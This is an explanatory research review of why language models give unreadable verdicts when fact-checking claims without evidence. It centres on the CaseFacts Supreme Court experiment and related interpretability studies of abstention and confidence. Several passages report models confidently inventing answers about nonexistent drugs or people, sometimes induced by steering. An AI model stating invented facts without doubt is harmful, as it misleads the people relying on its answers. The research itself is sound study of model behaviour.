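# Why language models break the answer format when they judge claims without evidence

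## Judging a claim with evidence and without it

Automated fact-checking uses software to decide whether a statement is true. Many current systems make this decision with a large language model, a program trained on a very large body of text to predict which words come next, which enables it to answer questions in ordinary prose. The statement being checked is the *claim*, and the label the model must return, such as "consistent" or "inconsistent", is the *verdict*.

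A model can judge a claim under two conditions. In the *grounded condition*, it receives the claim with evidence, usually a passage of text, and must judge the claim against that evidence. In the *closed-book condition*, it receives only the claim and must rely on what it learned in training. The prompts for the two conditions can be very similar. *Evaluating and Improving Evidence-Grounded Fact-Checking in LLMs via Multi-Round Evidence Ablation* (2026) includes one that tells the model to "verify the claim strictly against the provided evidence" and another that tells it to verify the claim "using general knowledge". Even so, the replies can differ in whether software can read them. In *CaseFacts*, Putta, Devasier and Li (2026) had a model check claims about US Supreme Court cases. Many of its replies without evidence broke the requested format, while none of its replies with evidence did.

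### Two different tasks

With evidence, the model compares two texts. Suppose the claim is "The Danube flows through four capital cities", and the evidence is a sentence listing the capitals on the river as Vienna, Bratislava, Budapest and Belgrade. The model has to match the subject, count the capitals and report that the texts agree, which takes no knowledge of geography. If the sentence mistakenly listed three capitals, the right verdict would be "inconsistent", even though the claim is true. In *Leveraging LLM Parametric Knowledge for Fact Checking without Retrieval*, Vazhentsev, Marina and colleagues (2026) say that a check against retrieved text tests faithfulness to that text, while a check without retrieval tests factual correctness. Their example is the claim that the Eiffel Tower is in Paris, which a closed-book checker must assess without consulting a database.

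Without evidence, the model must recall the fact and judge whether it knows the fact well enough to answer. A half-remembered list (Vienna, Budapest, Belgrade, perhaps Bratislava) may or may not be good enough, and nothing in the prompt settles that. A similar problem arises in the grounded condition, where the passage may not address the point at issue, but anyone can find that gap by reading the passage, whereas any gap in the closed-book condition is in the model's own knowledge.

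Language models can judge many claims correctly without evidence. In *Context Shapes LLMs Retrieval-Augmented Fact-Checking Effectiveness*, Bernardelle, Civelli and colleagues (2026) gave five open models the same claims, first alone and then with evidence, and asked for one of two labels. Across three datasets, accuracy ranged from 0.53 to 0.83 without evidence and from 0.61 to 0.85 with it. Evidence improved accuracy by one to twenty percentage points, depending on the model and dataset, so how much accuracy a model loses without evidence depends heavily on which claims it is judging.

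The names for these conditions predate the current models. *Fact-Checking Complex Claims with Program-Guided Reasoning* (Pan, Wu and colleagues, 2023) sorts fact-checking into three settings by the sources the checker can use. In the gold-evidence setting, the checker receives documents that somebody chose in advance because they settle whether the claim is true. In the open-book setting, the checker must first search a large collection such as Wikipedia and then judge the claim using the results. In the closed-book setting, it has no outside source. The gold-evidence setting gives the clearest contrast with the closed-book setting because a wrong verdict can't be the result of a bad search.

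### Missing information and contradiction

In 2021 there was already reason to doubt that a language model can identify claims it lacks the information to judge. In *Scaling Language Models*, Rae, Borgeaud and colleagues (2021) tested Gopher, a model with 280 billion parameters (the numbers adjusted during training), on FEVER, a dataset of claims derived from Wikipedia sentences. Each claim is labelled supported, refuted or not enough information. In the closed-book version, the researchers showed the model 15 solved examples and a new claim without evidence, then recorded the probability it gave each label. A simple statistical classifier turned those probabilities into a decision.

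Gopher reached 50% accuracy on the three labels, where guessing among equally common labels would give a third. It reached 78% when choosing only between supported and refuted. Separating refuted claims from those with not enough information was harder, and performance on this stopped improving with model size at about a billion parameters. Rae and colleagues concluded that the models were confusing a lack of information with contradiction.

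Some of that confusion may come from the labels. FEVER's annotators chose "not enough information" when they could find no relevant evidence in Wikipedia, but a model may have learned the missing fact elsewhere. *Evidence Absence Is Not Evidence Insufficiency* (2026) explains that the label is meant to apply when a particular set of evidence does not establish whether the claim is true or false. Without any evidence, the label only makes sense as a description of the model's own knowledge, which is not what the annotators recorded. The Gopher test also can't show whether a model would break the answer format, because the researchers read probabilities directly from the model instead of having it write a reply.

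Models newer than Gopher still confuse insufficient evidence with refutation, even when they are given evidence. The fact-checking prompt in *LLMpedia* (2026) includes a strict rule, with worked examples, that evidence never refutes a claim just by not mentioning it, because a judge model without the rule treats "does not mention" as "refutes". *Where Do Fact-Checking Errors Arise?* (2026) notes that in the second AVeriTeC shared task, a fact-checking competition, no system scored above 0.1 on the classes for insufficient and conflicting evidence.

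The closed-book results of Bernardelle and colleagues show a similar but less uniform pattern. On the FEVEROUS dataset, Llama-3.1-70B recognised 34% of the true claims and 91% of the false ones, roughly as expected if the model called unfamiliar claims false. But Qwen2.5-7B showed the opposite tendency on the HOVER dataset, recognising 75% of the true claims and 38% of the false ones, so closed-book checking does not always produce this pattern.

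### From prompt to score

Evaluators now often let the model write its answer and have a program read it. One check of the Danube claim would go like this.

A script inserts the claim into a prompt template. The template states the task, lists the permitted verdicts ("consistent" and "inconsistent") and specifies the format of the reply. Putta and colleagues, for example, ask for a JSON object containing an explanation and a label. JSON is a widely used plain-text format for exchanging data between programs, with information stored in named fields between curly brackets. The model's reply should contain only this object.

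A program called the *parser* then reads the verdict from the reply. It finds the object and compares the contents of the "verdict" field with the two permitted labels. If the contents match one, a scoring program checks the verdict against the correct answer and records a hit or a miss. If the parser can't read a permitted verdict, the reply is a *format failure*, whatever the cause. The test's *coverage* is the share of items that yield a readable verdict.

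The designer of a check can make format failures rarer in at least two ways. One is to add an *escape value*, a permitted entry that lets the model decline without breaking the format. The "insufficient" verdict in LLMpedia's prompt is an example, and an empty entry, written as null in JSON, can serve the same purpose. The other is *constrained decoding*, in which software blocks any token (a word or piece of a word) that would break the format as the model writes. OpenAI says that *Structured Outputs*, its feature for developers, makes replies always fit a preset layout, with no missing fields or invented labels. But if the format has no escape value, the model must then give a verdict even when it would otherwise have declined.

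### Six replies to one claim

In this example, the prompt supplies no evidence, offers only the two labels and does not restrict the model's output. Here are six invented replies to the Danube claim, which is true, each with the result a strict parser would record.

| Kind of reply | What the model writes | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Correct verdict | `{"explanation": "Vienna, Bratislava, Budapest and Belgrade lie on it.", "verdict": "consistent"}` | Readable, right |
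| Wrong verdict | `{"explanation": "Only Vienna, Budapest and Belgrade lie on it.", "verdict": "inconsistent"}` | Readable, wrong |
| Hedged verdict | `{"explanation": "Probably four, but I am not sure about Bratislava.", "verdict": "consistent"}` | Readable, right |
| Refusal in prose | I do not have enough information to say how many capitals the Danube passes through. | Format failure |
| Label not offered | `{"explanation": "I cannot recall the full list.", "verdict": "uncertain"}` | Format failure |
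| Broken JSON | `{"explanation": "Vienna, Bratislava, Budapest and Belgrade lie on it.", "verdict": "consistent` | Format failure |

The evaluator's log shows three readable verdicts and three format failures, so coverage is one half. Those totals alone don't establish that the model was unsure half the time.

The refusal in prose and the "uncertain" label are both *abstentions*, meaning that the model declines to give a verdict. Both are also *knowledge refusals*, because the model gives lack of information as its reason, whereas a safety refusal would cite possible harm. The broken JSON expresses no doubt. The model had the right answer but left off a quotation mark and a bracket. The *hedge*, an answer with words that weaken the model's commitment to it, does express doubt about Bratislava, but it counts as a success because the parser doesn't check the explanation. The failure count therefore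 includes a reply that expresses no doubt and misses one that does. If the model had put its hedge in the verdict field, as "probably consistent", the same doubt would have counted as a failure.

The count also depends on how strict the parser is. *Evaluating the Reliability and Fidelity of Automated Judgment Systems* (2026) describes a screening test that required candidate judge models to return valid JSON in at least 90% of responses. Gemini 1.5 Pro struggled with the format, and the researchers loosened their parser for the later steps because they didn't want to lose a leading model so early. A looser parser would probably accept the broken Danube reply, but not necessarily the others. The alternative parser in *What Changes When Fact-Verification Scores Improve?* (2026) accepts unambiguous variants of a label but still rejects conflicting labels, markers of uncertainty and empty replies,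 so it too groups expressions of doubt with malformed output.

Separating refusals from malformed output can substantially change the measured rate of format failure. Bellibatlu, Raff and Zhang (2026) recorded the two separately when they tested models as judges in *JudgeSense*. On one task, choosing the more relevant of two medical passages, 1,000 calls to Claude Sonnet 4.5 produced 583 verdicts, 249 refusals and 168 malformed replies. The format failure rate is 41.7% if refusals count as failures, and 22.4% if they are excluded from the total. The model's provider flagged these refusals, and Bellibatlu and colleagues attribute them to safety behaviour, so they are not evidence that the model lacked knowledge. The same model also used a label it had not been offered, returning "UNCLEAR" four times on a factuality task that allowed only YES or NO.

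In other work, the failures have been simple malfunctions. In *Do LLMs Overthink Basic Math Reasoning?* (2025), researchers checked 500 sampled replies by hand and found that the parser had failed on 1.3% of them. The causes were contradictory answers, answers lost in thousands of tokens of text, and endlessly repeated characters. Only six or seven replies failed, too few to say much about how common each cause is.

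An evaluator can distinguish refusals, unreadable answers and software errors with little effort. *JMed48k* (2026), a benchmark built from Japanese medical licensing exams, does so in its scoring rules, although it counts all three as wrong. When the researchers removed the images that some questions depend on, models of the GPT-5 family occasionally abstained without breaking the answer format, returning well-formed JSON with an empty answer and a note that the figure was missing.

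Reading the replies helps, but it does not always reveal why a model broke the format. In *How large language models judge and influence human cooperation*, Pires, Samson and colleagues (2025) asked 21 models to make a moral judgement that required no factual recall: whether a person in a short story was "good" or "bad" after helping or not helping someone. The parser often could not read Llama 2 13B's replies because they added long explanations containing both words. It also failed on replies in which Claude 3.7 Sonnet declined to judge "based solely on this limited information". That wording reads like a refusal for lack of knowledge, but the researchers attributed it to the model's ethical guidelines because such replies were more common when the person in the story had refused to help.

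## The experiment with Supreme Court claims

The 38% figure for unreadable closed-book replies comes from a side experiment. While building CaseFacts, a benchmark (a standard test set) of 6,294 claims about what US Supreme Court decisions mean, Putta and colleagues had a model check a large pool of draft claims against summaries of the cases behind them. They also ran the check without the summaries, which they called the "naive factuality check" and reported in one paragraph and half of a small table. They published the work in July 2026 at the annual meeting of the Association for Computational Linguistics, but the counts below come from the version they posted that January.

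### Where the claims came from

CaseFacts tests whether software can connect everyday statements about the law with the language judges use. For example, someone might say that the Supreme Court banned school prayer, while the legal text refers to state officials composing an official prayer. To get claims in everyday language, Putta and colleagues began with Oyez, an online archive of the Court's work. Its legal experts summarise cases under headings that include the facts, the legal question and the conclusion. As of July 2025, 3,299 cases had all three.

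A language model, Qwen3-Next-80B-A3B-Thinking, read each summary and wrote claims based on it, producing 10,471 in total, a little over three per case. Its instructions were to state truthfully and in plain words what the law allows or does not allow, with one central idea per claim. Claims could not apply only to the parties. They also could not include the case name or other identifying information, because one task in the finished benchmark is to find the case behind a claim, and a name would give away the answer.

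Because the writing model could make mistakes, a model from a different family then checked whether the three-part summary supported each claim. Putta and colleagues discarded the claims it judged unsupported. In this report's terms, the factuality check was a grounded condition with gold evidence. The evidence matched the claims unusually well because each claim had been written from the same summary.

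### The counts

| Result | With the case summary | Without it |
|---|---|---|
| Consistent | 8,987 (85.83%) | 5,964 (56.96%) |
| Inconsistent | 1,483 (14.16%) | 491 (4.69%) |
| Format failure | None | 4,016 (38.35%) |

Coverage fell from 100% to about 62%. The closed-book counts add up to 10,471, but the grounded counts add up to 10,470. Elsewhere Putta and colleagues report 1,484 rejected claims, which accounts for the missing claim, so the table probably contains an error. Even if the missing claim were an unreported format failure, it would be one in more than ten thousand.

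The model returned both readable verdicts less often without the summaries. If 1,484 is the correct number of rejections, it returned "consistent" 3,023 fewer times and "inconsistent" 993 fewer times.

Putta and colleagues do not explicitly name the model that produced the closed-book replies. To check claims after they were generated, they used gemma-3-27b-it, an open Google model with 27 billion parameters. They chose a different family from the model that wrote the claims because models tend to favour their own output. They refer to the closed-book model only as "the LLM", but they present that run as the regular factuality check with the evidence left out, so Gemma very probably did both. If another model did the closed-book run, the difference between the columns might have nothing to do with evidence.

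All the models ran at a temperature of 0.6 and a top-p of 0.9. Temperature controls how random the choice of each token is, and a top-p of 0.9 limits the choice to the most likely tokens whose probabilities add up to 90%. With these settings, the same prompt can produce a readable reply on one run and an unreadable one on the next. The table has only one result per claim, so it doesn't include how often that happened. Across 10,471 claims, though, this randomness would change the failure rate by about a percentage point, far too little to explain a gap of 38 points.

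### The explanation that Putta and colleagues offer

Putta and colleagues define an error as a reply that does not follow the requested format. They take the high number of errors as a sign that the model is "more hesitant to process" a claim without evidence, possibly because the prompt tells it to decide from internal knowledge that "is not sufficient". The model never broke the format when it had the evidence, even though they describe the two prompts as "quite similar".

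The counts are strong evidence that something about the closed-book run caused the failures. They are much weaker evidence of hesitation, because the total does not separate refusals from malformed replies. The argument that the missing evidence caused the failures depends on how similar the prompts are.

### The two prompts compared

Putta and colleagues print both prompts in full. This table paraphrases them in order.

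| Part of the prompt | With the case summary | Without it |
|---|---|---|
| Role | A legal expert | The same |
| Material to read | A short claim about a Supreme Court case, plus its facts, question and conclusion | A short claim about a Supreme Court case |
| Decision | Whether the claim is consistent or inconsistent with the case evidence | Whether the claim is consistent with the details of the case |
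| Basis for the decision | Only the evidence supplied | Internal knowledge of the case |
| When not to answer "consistent" | When the evidence does not support the claim | When the model is unsure or does not know the case |
| Outside knowledge and assumptions | Forbidden | No rule |
| Inventing information that the evidence lacks | Forbidden | No rule |
| Output | A JSON object with an explanation and a label | Identical |

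The output instructions are the same in both prompts, including two oddities that could well cause format errors. The label goes in a field named "contradiction", so a model that finds nothing wrong with a claim has to write "consistent" there. The template then has a comma and a line containing only three dots, which is not valid JSON and might encourage a model to add fields of its own. But the template produced no failures in the grounded run, so it can't explain the gap by itself. At most, it causes failures in combination with something else in the closed-book prompt.

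The closed-book prompt had to drop the rule against outside knowledge, because the task requires using it. The prompt could have kept some form of the rule against invention, though it's hard to see how dropping that rule would make a model break the format. A small change in the wording of the decision may matter more. The grounded prompt's opening instructions include both possible findings, while the closed-book prompt's include only "consistent", and "inconsistent" appears just once in that prompt, inside the output template.

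In the grounded run, the model is told not to answer "consistent" when the summary does not support the claim, and "inconsistent" is a tolerable label for such a claim. In the closed-book run, the same rule applies when the model is unsure or does not know the case. The only other label is still "inconsistent", which ordinarily means that the claim conflicts with the case, even though the model may know nothing about the case. The prompt never says that "inconsistent" also covers doubt, and it offers no separate label for doubt. A model in doubt can answer "inconsistent" anyway, answer "consistent" against the rule, or write something that the parser will reject.

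Without the summaries, the number of "inconsistent" verdicts fell by two thirds, to 491. If the model had routinely used that label when it was unsure, the number should have risen. However often the model was unsure, it must have mostly answered "consistent" or given an unreadable reply.

The grounded run also had only two labels and a rule against one of them, and the model followed the format every time. This is some evidence that a narrow choice of labels doesn't break the format on its own. The evidence is limited because the model checked each claim against the summary it came from, which would seldom omit the point being checked.

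### A case with no name

The closed-book prompt asks about "the details of the case" without identifying the case, and Putta and colleagues had kept names and other identifying information out of the claims. This hardly matters in the grounded run, because the summary describes the case. In the closed-book run, the model has to work out which of the Court's many decisions the claim came from before it can compare the claim with that decision.

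A model may easily connect a claim about school prayer with *Engel v. Vitale* (1962), which is famous. Other claims are much harder to connect with a case. One supported claim in the published dataset, from *CITGO Asphalt Refining Co. v. Frescati Shipping Co.*, concerns whether a clause in shipping contracts about where a vessel docks creates a duty to make sure that the place is free of hazards. A model could have learned a good deal about that decision in training and still not connect it with the claim.

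Putta and colleagues later searched the benchmark for remaining names and found few that gave a useful clue. An automatic name finder flagged about a quarter of the claims, mostly because they mentioned "The United States", a statute or a legal body. A language model also checked the claims and found a relevant name in only 154 of them, or 2.5%.

Some claims fit more than one case. Putta and colleagues used a checking model to compare 15,874 pairs of closely similar claims from different cases, and it classified 1,955 pairs as making the same point. When a closed-book model is asked about "the case" behind one of those claims, more than one case would be correct.

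"Insufficient knowledge" can therefore mean two things in this experiment. The model may lack the relevant legal knowledge, or it may have that knowledge but too little information to identify the decision in question. Then a request for the case name would count as a format failure even though it was a reasonable response. An evaluator could fix that kind of failure by adding one line to the prompt, but this wouldn't fill a gap in the model's legal knowledge.

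The model returned 5,964 "consistent" verdicts even though the case name was missing. Taken literally, the prompt rules out "consistent" whenever the model does not know the case. So for each of those claims, the model either recognised the case from the legal point alone or ignored the rule and judged whether the claim sounded like good law. Putta and colleagues report nothing that distinguishes these possibilities. If the model mostly ignored the rule, the verdicts are weak evidence about its memory of particular cases.

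Leaving out the case can also change the right answer. Some claims state what an older decision held before the Court overturned it, and 500 claims in the finished benchmark are labeled "overruled" for this reason. Such a claim is consistent with the summary of the older case, but a model working from memory might judge it against current law and call it inconsistent, or fail to choose either label. If the draft pool contained about as many of these claims, they could account for only a small part of the 4,016 failures.

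### What the totals leave open

All 10,471 claims were meant to be true. Putta and colleagues created false claims for CaseFacts later, by having a model write plausible negations of claims that had already passed the checks, so the closed-book run included no deliberately false claims. A program that always printed "consistent" would have seemed highly accurate, so the 5,964 "consistent" verdicts don't measure how well the model separates true claims from false ones. The run also can't show whether a model breaks the format more often on false claims than on true ones.

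The claims rejected in the grounded run are a poor substitute for false claims, because the model had to reject anything the summary did not support, even a correct statement of law. Putta and colleagues tested the judge's reliability by repeating the factuality check on the 500 claims in the human-annotated test set, and they counted 487 of its decisions as correct. But the supported claims in that set had already passed the same check, so the test gives little information about how many of the original 1,484 rejections were mistakes.

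Putta and colleagues give only totals for each run and don't match the two results for each claim. But even if the model failed on all 1,484 claims it rejected with evidence, the remaining 2,532 failures, or 63% of the total, would be on claims it accepted with evidence. So defective claims can't be the main source of the failures. The totals don't show whether failures are more common for obscure cases, as they should be if lack of knowledge caused them.

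The paper prints none of the failed replies, which would be the most direct evidence. The published dataset gives the text of each claim, the cases behind it, any overruling case and the label, but not the checking model's replies. Putta and colleagues also do not say how many of the 4,016 errors were of each kind, or how strict their parser was.

### The GPT-4o baseline

CaseFacts includes another closed-book test, which is easy to confuse with this one because Putta and colleagues call both "naive". In it, OpenAI's GPT-4o judged claims from the finished benchmark as supported, refuted or overruled, and named the cases that justified its verdict. The prompt listed all 3,299 case names to choose from and instructed the model not to guess, but also to give its "best estimate" if unsure. These instructions partly conflict, but together they give an unsure model a way to answer within the format.

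GPT-4o gave the right verdict on 60.0% of the claims without web search and on 57.4% with it. Always answering "supported" would have scored 56%, since 280 of the 500 test claims are supported. Putta and colleagues attribute the drop partly to search results that were only loosely relevant or that led the model to cases outside the list. Because the model was given search results rather than gold evidence, this experiment does not repeat the comparison between gold evidence and no evidence.

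Putta and colleagues report no format failures for GPT-4o in either version and do not say how they would have scored one. If they counted unreadable replies as wrong, the accuracy figure roughly limits how many there could have been. A 38% failure rate would have left about 308 readable replies out of 500, and 300 of those would have had to be right. That is hard to believe on a test where the model otherwise did little better than a constant answer. GPT-4o therefore probably broke the format much less often than the model in the factuality check. The instruction to give a best estimate may have helped, but GPT-4o is also a different model, it had a third label available, and it could use the list of case names to work out which case a claim was about.

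## The view that the model holds back because it does not know

Putta and colleagues suggest that the model hesitated because it did not know enough to judge the claim. For this to be right, a model must have an internal signal that it lacks the relevant knowledge, and the signal must cause it to decline. The model must also decline in ordinary prose, or in some other unreadable form, when the prompt asks for a JSON object. There is good evidence that some models have such a signal and that it affects whether they decline. None of the studies below measured format failures, so the claim that declining breaks the format is an inference.

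### Features for familiar and unfamiliar names

Each layer of a language model represents every token of the text as a long list of numbers, called activations. A *direction* is a fixed pattern in those numbers, and researchers can measure how strongly the activations match it. They often find useful directions by training a sparse autoencoder, a separate network that rewrites the activations as a sum of a few directions from a very large set. Many of these directions correspond to something a person can name.

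In *Do I Know This Entity?*, Ferrando, Obeso and colleagues (2024) used sparse autoencoders to look for directions that separate names a model can recall facts about from names it can't. They took basketball players, films, cities and songs from Wikidata and prompted two sizes of Google's Gemma 2 to complete sentences about them. A name counted as known if the model got at least two facts right and as unknown if it got every fact wrong. The researchers discarded the rest.

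They then measured how often each direction was active on the last token of known names and of unknown names. The difference between the two rates is the direction's separation score. For example, a direction active on 80% of unknown names and 5% of known ones would score 0.75 as a detector of unknown names. Since they wanted directions that worked for any kind of name, they ranked each one by its lowest score across the four kinds. They also excluded directions that were often active on random text. The best directions were in the middle layers.

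The top known-entity direction was active on "Michael Jordan" and the film *12 Angry Men*. The top unknown-entity direction was active on the misspelling "Michael Joordan" and the invented title *20 Angry Men*. It was also active more often on 283 songs released after the models' training data ended.

### Steering a model towards refusal

To test whether these directions affect behaviour, Ferrando and colleagues used *steering*, which adds a multiple of a direction to the activations while the model processes the prompt:

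new activations = old activations + α × direction

The researchers steered the chat version of the smaller Gemma 2 model on 100 questions about unknown entities, and counted knowledge refusals by searching the replies for stock phrases. Adding the unknown-entity direction made the model refuse almost every question, while adding the known-entity direction made refusals slightly less common. Refusals fell sharply when they altered the model's weights so that no layer could write to the unknown-entity direction.

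In one example, the unsteered model declined to answer a question about Wilson Brown, a basketball player who does not exist, but it invented an answer when the known-entity direction was added. In another, adding the unknown-entity direction made the model refuse a question about a well-known player. Steering had similar but weaker effects in the larger Gemma 2 model and in Llama 3.1 8B.

The unknown-entity direction also interfered with recall. In the later layers, some components attend to the name and copy facts about it to the position where the model forms its answer. When the researchers added the direction, these components attended less to the name, even if it was known.

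The sparse autoencoders were trained on the base model, which Google had trained only to predict text, yet the directions controlled refusals in the chat model. Ferrando and colleagues infer that the later chat training taught the model to refuse based on a signal that already existed. Google's report on Gemma 2 mentions training examples that encourage refusals to reduce invented facts, and these could plausibly have taught the model to decline.

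*Abstention Direction in Large Language Models* (Itai, Hirako and Yamagiwa, 2026) describes a related 2025 finding by Lindsey and colleagues that refusal is the default and that features for known entities switch it off. When those features switch it off by mistake, the model makes up an answer.

The difference between the two mechanisms matters for CaseFacts because its claims leave out case names. An unknown-entity feature responds only to unfamiliar names, and these claims may not contain any. If refusal is the default, the model might still refuse because the claim contains no name it recognises. Neither study tested claims of this kind.

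### Does the model normally use these features?

Steering can change a model's behaviour through a feature that the model hardly uses on its own. Ferrando and colleagues added a vector about twice as large as the activations, which could trigger processes that ordinary text never does. In *Does the Model Use the Feature?*, Che and Li (2026) tested this possibility on the same Gemma 2 model and features.

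Repeating the original steering on 400 questions about unknown entities raised abstention from 33% to 79%. Setting the unknown-entity feature to a high but naturally occurring value, near the 95th percentile of its normal range, at only the last token of the name raised abstention by 1.5 percentage points, which is indistinguishable from no change. Setting the feature at that token to the extreme value reached by the original steering raised abstention by 12 points.

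Che and Li also compared 148 matched pairs of questions, with one question in each pair about a known entity and the other about an unknown one. The model abstained 27.7 points more often on the unknown entities. Copying the feature's value from each unknown-entity question into its partner reproduced 12% of that difference, and copying in the other direction removed 7%. Neither effect was clearly different from zero. So although changing this feature is an effective way to control the model, the feature probably contributes little to ordinary refusals.

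This is a serious objection to the published features, but a weaker one to the idea that models have some kind of signal. Che and Li also tested a broader direction, the average difference between a model's activations on known and unknown names. In Llama 3.1 8B, copying natural values of this direction into known-entity questions reproduced 89% of the difference in abstention. Removing it from unknown-entity questions eliminated only 7%, perhaps because later parts of the model compensated. In Gemma, the figures were 27% and 61%. These results suggest that natural activations carry information that affects abstention, but no single feature or direction found so far accounts for it.

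### Confidence in the model that checked the claims

The evidence closest to CaseFacts comes from *Causal Evidence that Language Models use Confidence to Drive Behavior* (Kumaran, Daw and colleagues, 2026). One of its four main models was Gemma 3 27B, which very probably also produced the closed-book replies in CaseFacts.

The researchers gave each model 1,000 factual questions with four possible answers and no way to abstain. They recorded the probability the model gave its chosen answer and adjusted these probabilities to match its accuracy more closely. Then they asked the same questions with a fifth option for abstaining. GPT-4o took that option 56.6% of the time. A rise of ten percentage points in its first-round confidence predicted a drop of about twelve points in its chance of abstaining. Confidence had roughly ten times the effect of the question's difficulty or subject matter. Because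 the researchers measured confidence before abstention was possible, the option to abstain can't have influenced the measurement.

Kumaran and colleagues then steered Gemma 3 27B on 500 questions. Without steering, it abstained on 28.2% of them. At the strongest settings, steering towards low confidence raised abstention to 66.5%, and steering towards high confidence lowered it to 7.0%. The added vectors were at most 6% of the size of the activations, compared with about 200% in the work on entity features. Che and Li's objection to extreme steering is therefore weaker here, although Kumaran and colleagues did not test natural values as Che and Li did.

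The experiment has a different weakness, which is that the direction may partly encode a preference for the fifth option as well as confidence in an answer. The researchers found the direction by comparing questions on which the model strongly preferred its best answer to abstaining with questions on which that preference was weak. Their estimate that about 67% of the effect came from shifts in confidence has a similar problem. The model abstains when the fifth option is the most probable, so moving probability from that option to the others reduces abstention almost by definition. The first-round predictions are better evidence that confidence matters, though they are correlations.

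In the last part of the study, the researchers told each model to abstain whenever its confidence was below a threshold, which they varied from 0 to 100%. If a model gave its confidence and the threshold equal weight, a one-point rise in confidence would offset a one-point rise in the threshold.

| Model | Points of threshold offset by one point of confidence |
|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 1.80 |
| Qwen 80B | 1.49 |
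| DeepSeek 671B | 1.05 |
| Gemma 3 27B | 0.66 |

Confidence outweighed the instructed threshold in GPT-4o and Qwen, but the threshold counted for more in Gemma. If a model's uncertainty can override a format instruction, one might expect this most in a model that gives its confidence extra weight, and Gemma weighted the two the opposite way. This is only weak evidence against the hesitation explanation, because a threshold is a different kind of instruction from a format.

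Gemma's abstention also depended heavily on the wording of the prompt. With the prompt that worked for the other models, Gemma abstained on fewer than 5% of questions until the threshold reached 80%. The researchers had to try 20 paraphrases to get reliable abstention, and used one that made Gemma abstain every time at a threshold of 100%. Gemma's behaviour on other prompts is therefore a poor guide to how well the closed-book prompt in CaseFacts, which rules out "consistent" when the model is unsure, causes abstention.

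Low confidence also doesn't always mean missing knowledge. When a question Gemma answered correctly was compared with one it answered wrongly, Gemma was more confident on the correct one only about 62% of the time, where chance would give 50%. For GPT-4o the figure was about 90%. So even if low confidence caused every failure in CaseFacts, the failures would not reliably show which cases Gemma knew.

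### Claims that are neither true nor false to a model

Two-label questions are based on the assumption that the model's knowledge favours one of the labels. In *The Trilemma of Truth in Large Language Models*, Savcisens and Eliassi-Rad (2026) argue that a third state is possible. They define a statement as true for a model if what the model learned in training supports it enough to pass some threshold, and false if its negation has enough support. If neither has enough, the statement is neither true nor false for that model, whatever the facts are.

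Suppose both thresholds are 0.8, and a model gives a claim about contract law a probability of 0.6 and its negation 0.4. "Consistent" is the more likely label, but neither probability reaches 0.8, so the model lacks enough support to give that label even if the claim is correct.

Savcisens and Eliassi-Rad looked for this state in 16 open models with about 3 to 14 billion parameters. They used simple statements about where cities are, what medicines treat and what words mean. For the "neither" category, they invented names, as in "The city of Staakess is located in Marbate." They trained *probes*, simple classifiers that read a model's activations, to recognise each of the three categories.

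Probes trained only on true and false statements often classified the invented statements as true or false with high confidence, even when the researchers added a statistical method for marking uncertain cases. Probes trained on all three categories separated them much better. The directions for true and false also weren't exact opposites, which they would be if the models represented truth on a single scale.

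The invented names are the weak point, because a probe could learn to recognise strange words without detecting whether the model has enough support for a statement. Savcisens and Eliassi-Rad acknowledge that statements with invented names may not capture how models represent unknown or ambiguous facts. The claims in CaseFacts are in ordinary language, so any unfamiliarity would have to come from the legal point.

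If the third state exists for such claims, neither "consistent" nor "inconsistent" describes it in the usual sense of the words, but a model in that state can still pick one of them. When Savcisens and Eliassi-Rad gave models their statements as multiple-choice questions, the models tended to overuse one label. Qwen-2.5-14B-Instruct, for example, chose "false" too often.

Ferrando and colleagues saw something similar when they asked the smaller Gemma 2 model whether it was sure it knew an entity and allowed only "yes" or "no". It favoured "yes" even for unknown entities, although its activations contained a direction that distinguished known entities from unknown ones. Adding the known-entity direction shifted the model slightly further towards "yes". They measured the probabilities of the two words, so the test can't show how often the model would have written something else. It does show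 that a model can contain information about what it doesn't know and still favour the wrong permitted answer.

### Confident answers about invented drugs

The hesitation explanation must also account for the cases in which models lack knowledge and answer anyway. Mo, Yang and colleagues (2026) studied this in *What's in a Name?* using drugs that do not exist. Real drug names often have a standard ending that indicates the drug's class, such as "-cillin" for penicillin-type antibiotics. The researchers attached real endings to meaningless stems to make names such as "dimicillin", and compared these with completely meaningless names such as "dimiglimto".

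They tested ten models, including Gemini 3 Flash, GPT-5-mini and several trained for medical use. One task asked what a drug was and offered four answers, including that the drug did not exist. Another asked ordinary user questions, such as whether the drug worked for a particular condition. In both tasks, the models accepted invented drugs whose names had real endings more often than those with meaningless names. In the multiple-choice task, this tendency was stronger in larger models. Most of the open-ended replies that treated an invented drug as real expressed no doubt.

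The models seldom explained where their answers came from. In one check, the researchers chose 70 drugs for which a model relied mainly on the ending, and replaced each drug's stem with a meaningless one. Qwen2.5-7B picked the definition implied by the ending for 41 of the 70 invented names, but mentioned the ending in its explanation only 8 times. Because the researchers selected the drugs this way, these figures don't show how often the model would do this in general.

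In the multiple-choice task, the models often gave the drug a definition even though the format let them reject it, so lack of knowledge does not always make a model hold back. The hesitation explanation could still hold if a real ending makes the name look familiar and so gives a false signal of knowledge. The models were more cautious about completely meaningless names, which fits this possibility.

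But this reply makes the CaseFacts results harder to explain. The claims in CaseFacts are in everyday language and most are correct, so they resemble "dimicillin" more than "dimiglimto". If familiarity prevents hesitation, many of them should have received a confident verdict. More than half were judged "consistent", but the hesitation explanation is incomplete without a reason why so many others received no readable verdict. One possible reason is that the prompt asked about a specific case, which led the model to focus on whether it could recall the decision rather than whether the claim sounded right.

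### Would declining break the format?

A model that declines to judge a claim could still do so inside the JSON object, by writing in the explanation field that it does not know the case and then choosing "inconsistent". Hesitation does not by itself explain why the model would abandon the object or put something unreadable in it.

Refusals on moral or safety grounds sometimes replace the requested answer, as Claude 3.7 Sonnet's did in the study by Pires and colleagues. If refusals for lack of knowledge arise in a similar way inside a model, they might break the format too.

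Son, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *A Unified Mechanistic Analysis of Knowledge- and Safety-Based Refusals*, tested how similar the two kinds of refusal are. They wrote 213 sets of four prompts. Each set contained a question about something fictional or unsupported, a similar request that a model should refuse on safety or privacy grounds, and an answerable version of each. A set might use the same wording to ask for the phone number of a fictional person and of a real private individual. They tested chat versions of Llama 3 8B, Qwen2.5 7B and Gemma 2 9B, and a copy of each that they had trained further on both kinds of refusal.

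For knowledge refusals and safety refusals separately, they subtracted the average activations on the answerable prompts from those on the refused prompts, which gave one direction for each kind. At the layer where the two directions matched best, their cosine similarity was between 0.70 and 0.79, depending on the model, where 1 means the same direction and 0 means unrelated directions. The researchers also report that 0.92 to 0.95 of each direction's length lies along a common direction, but this can be calculated from the cosine similarity, so it adds no further evidence.

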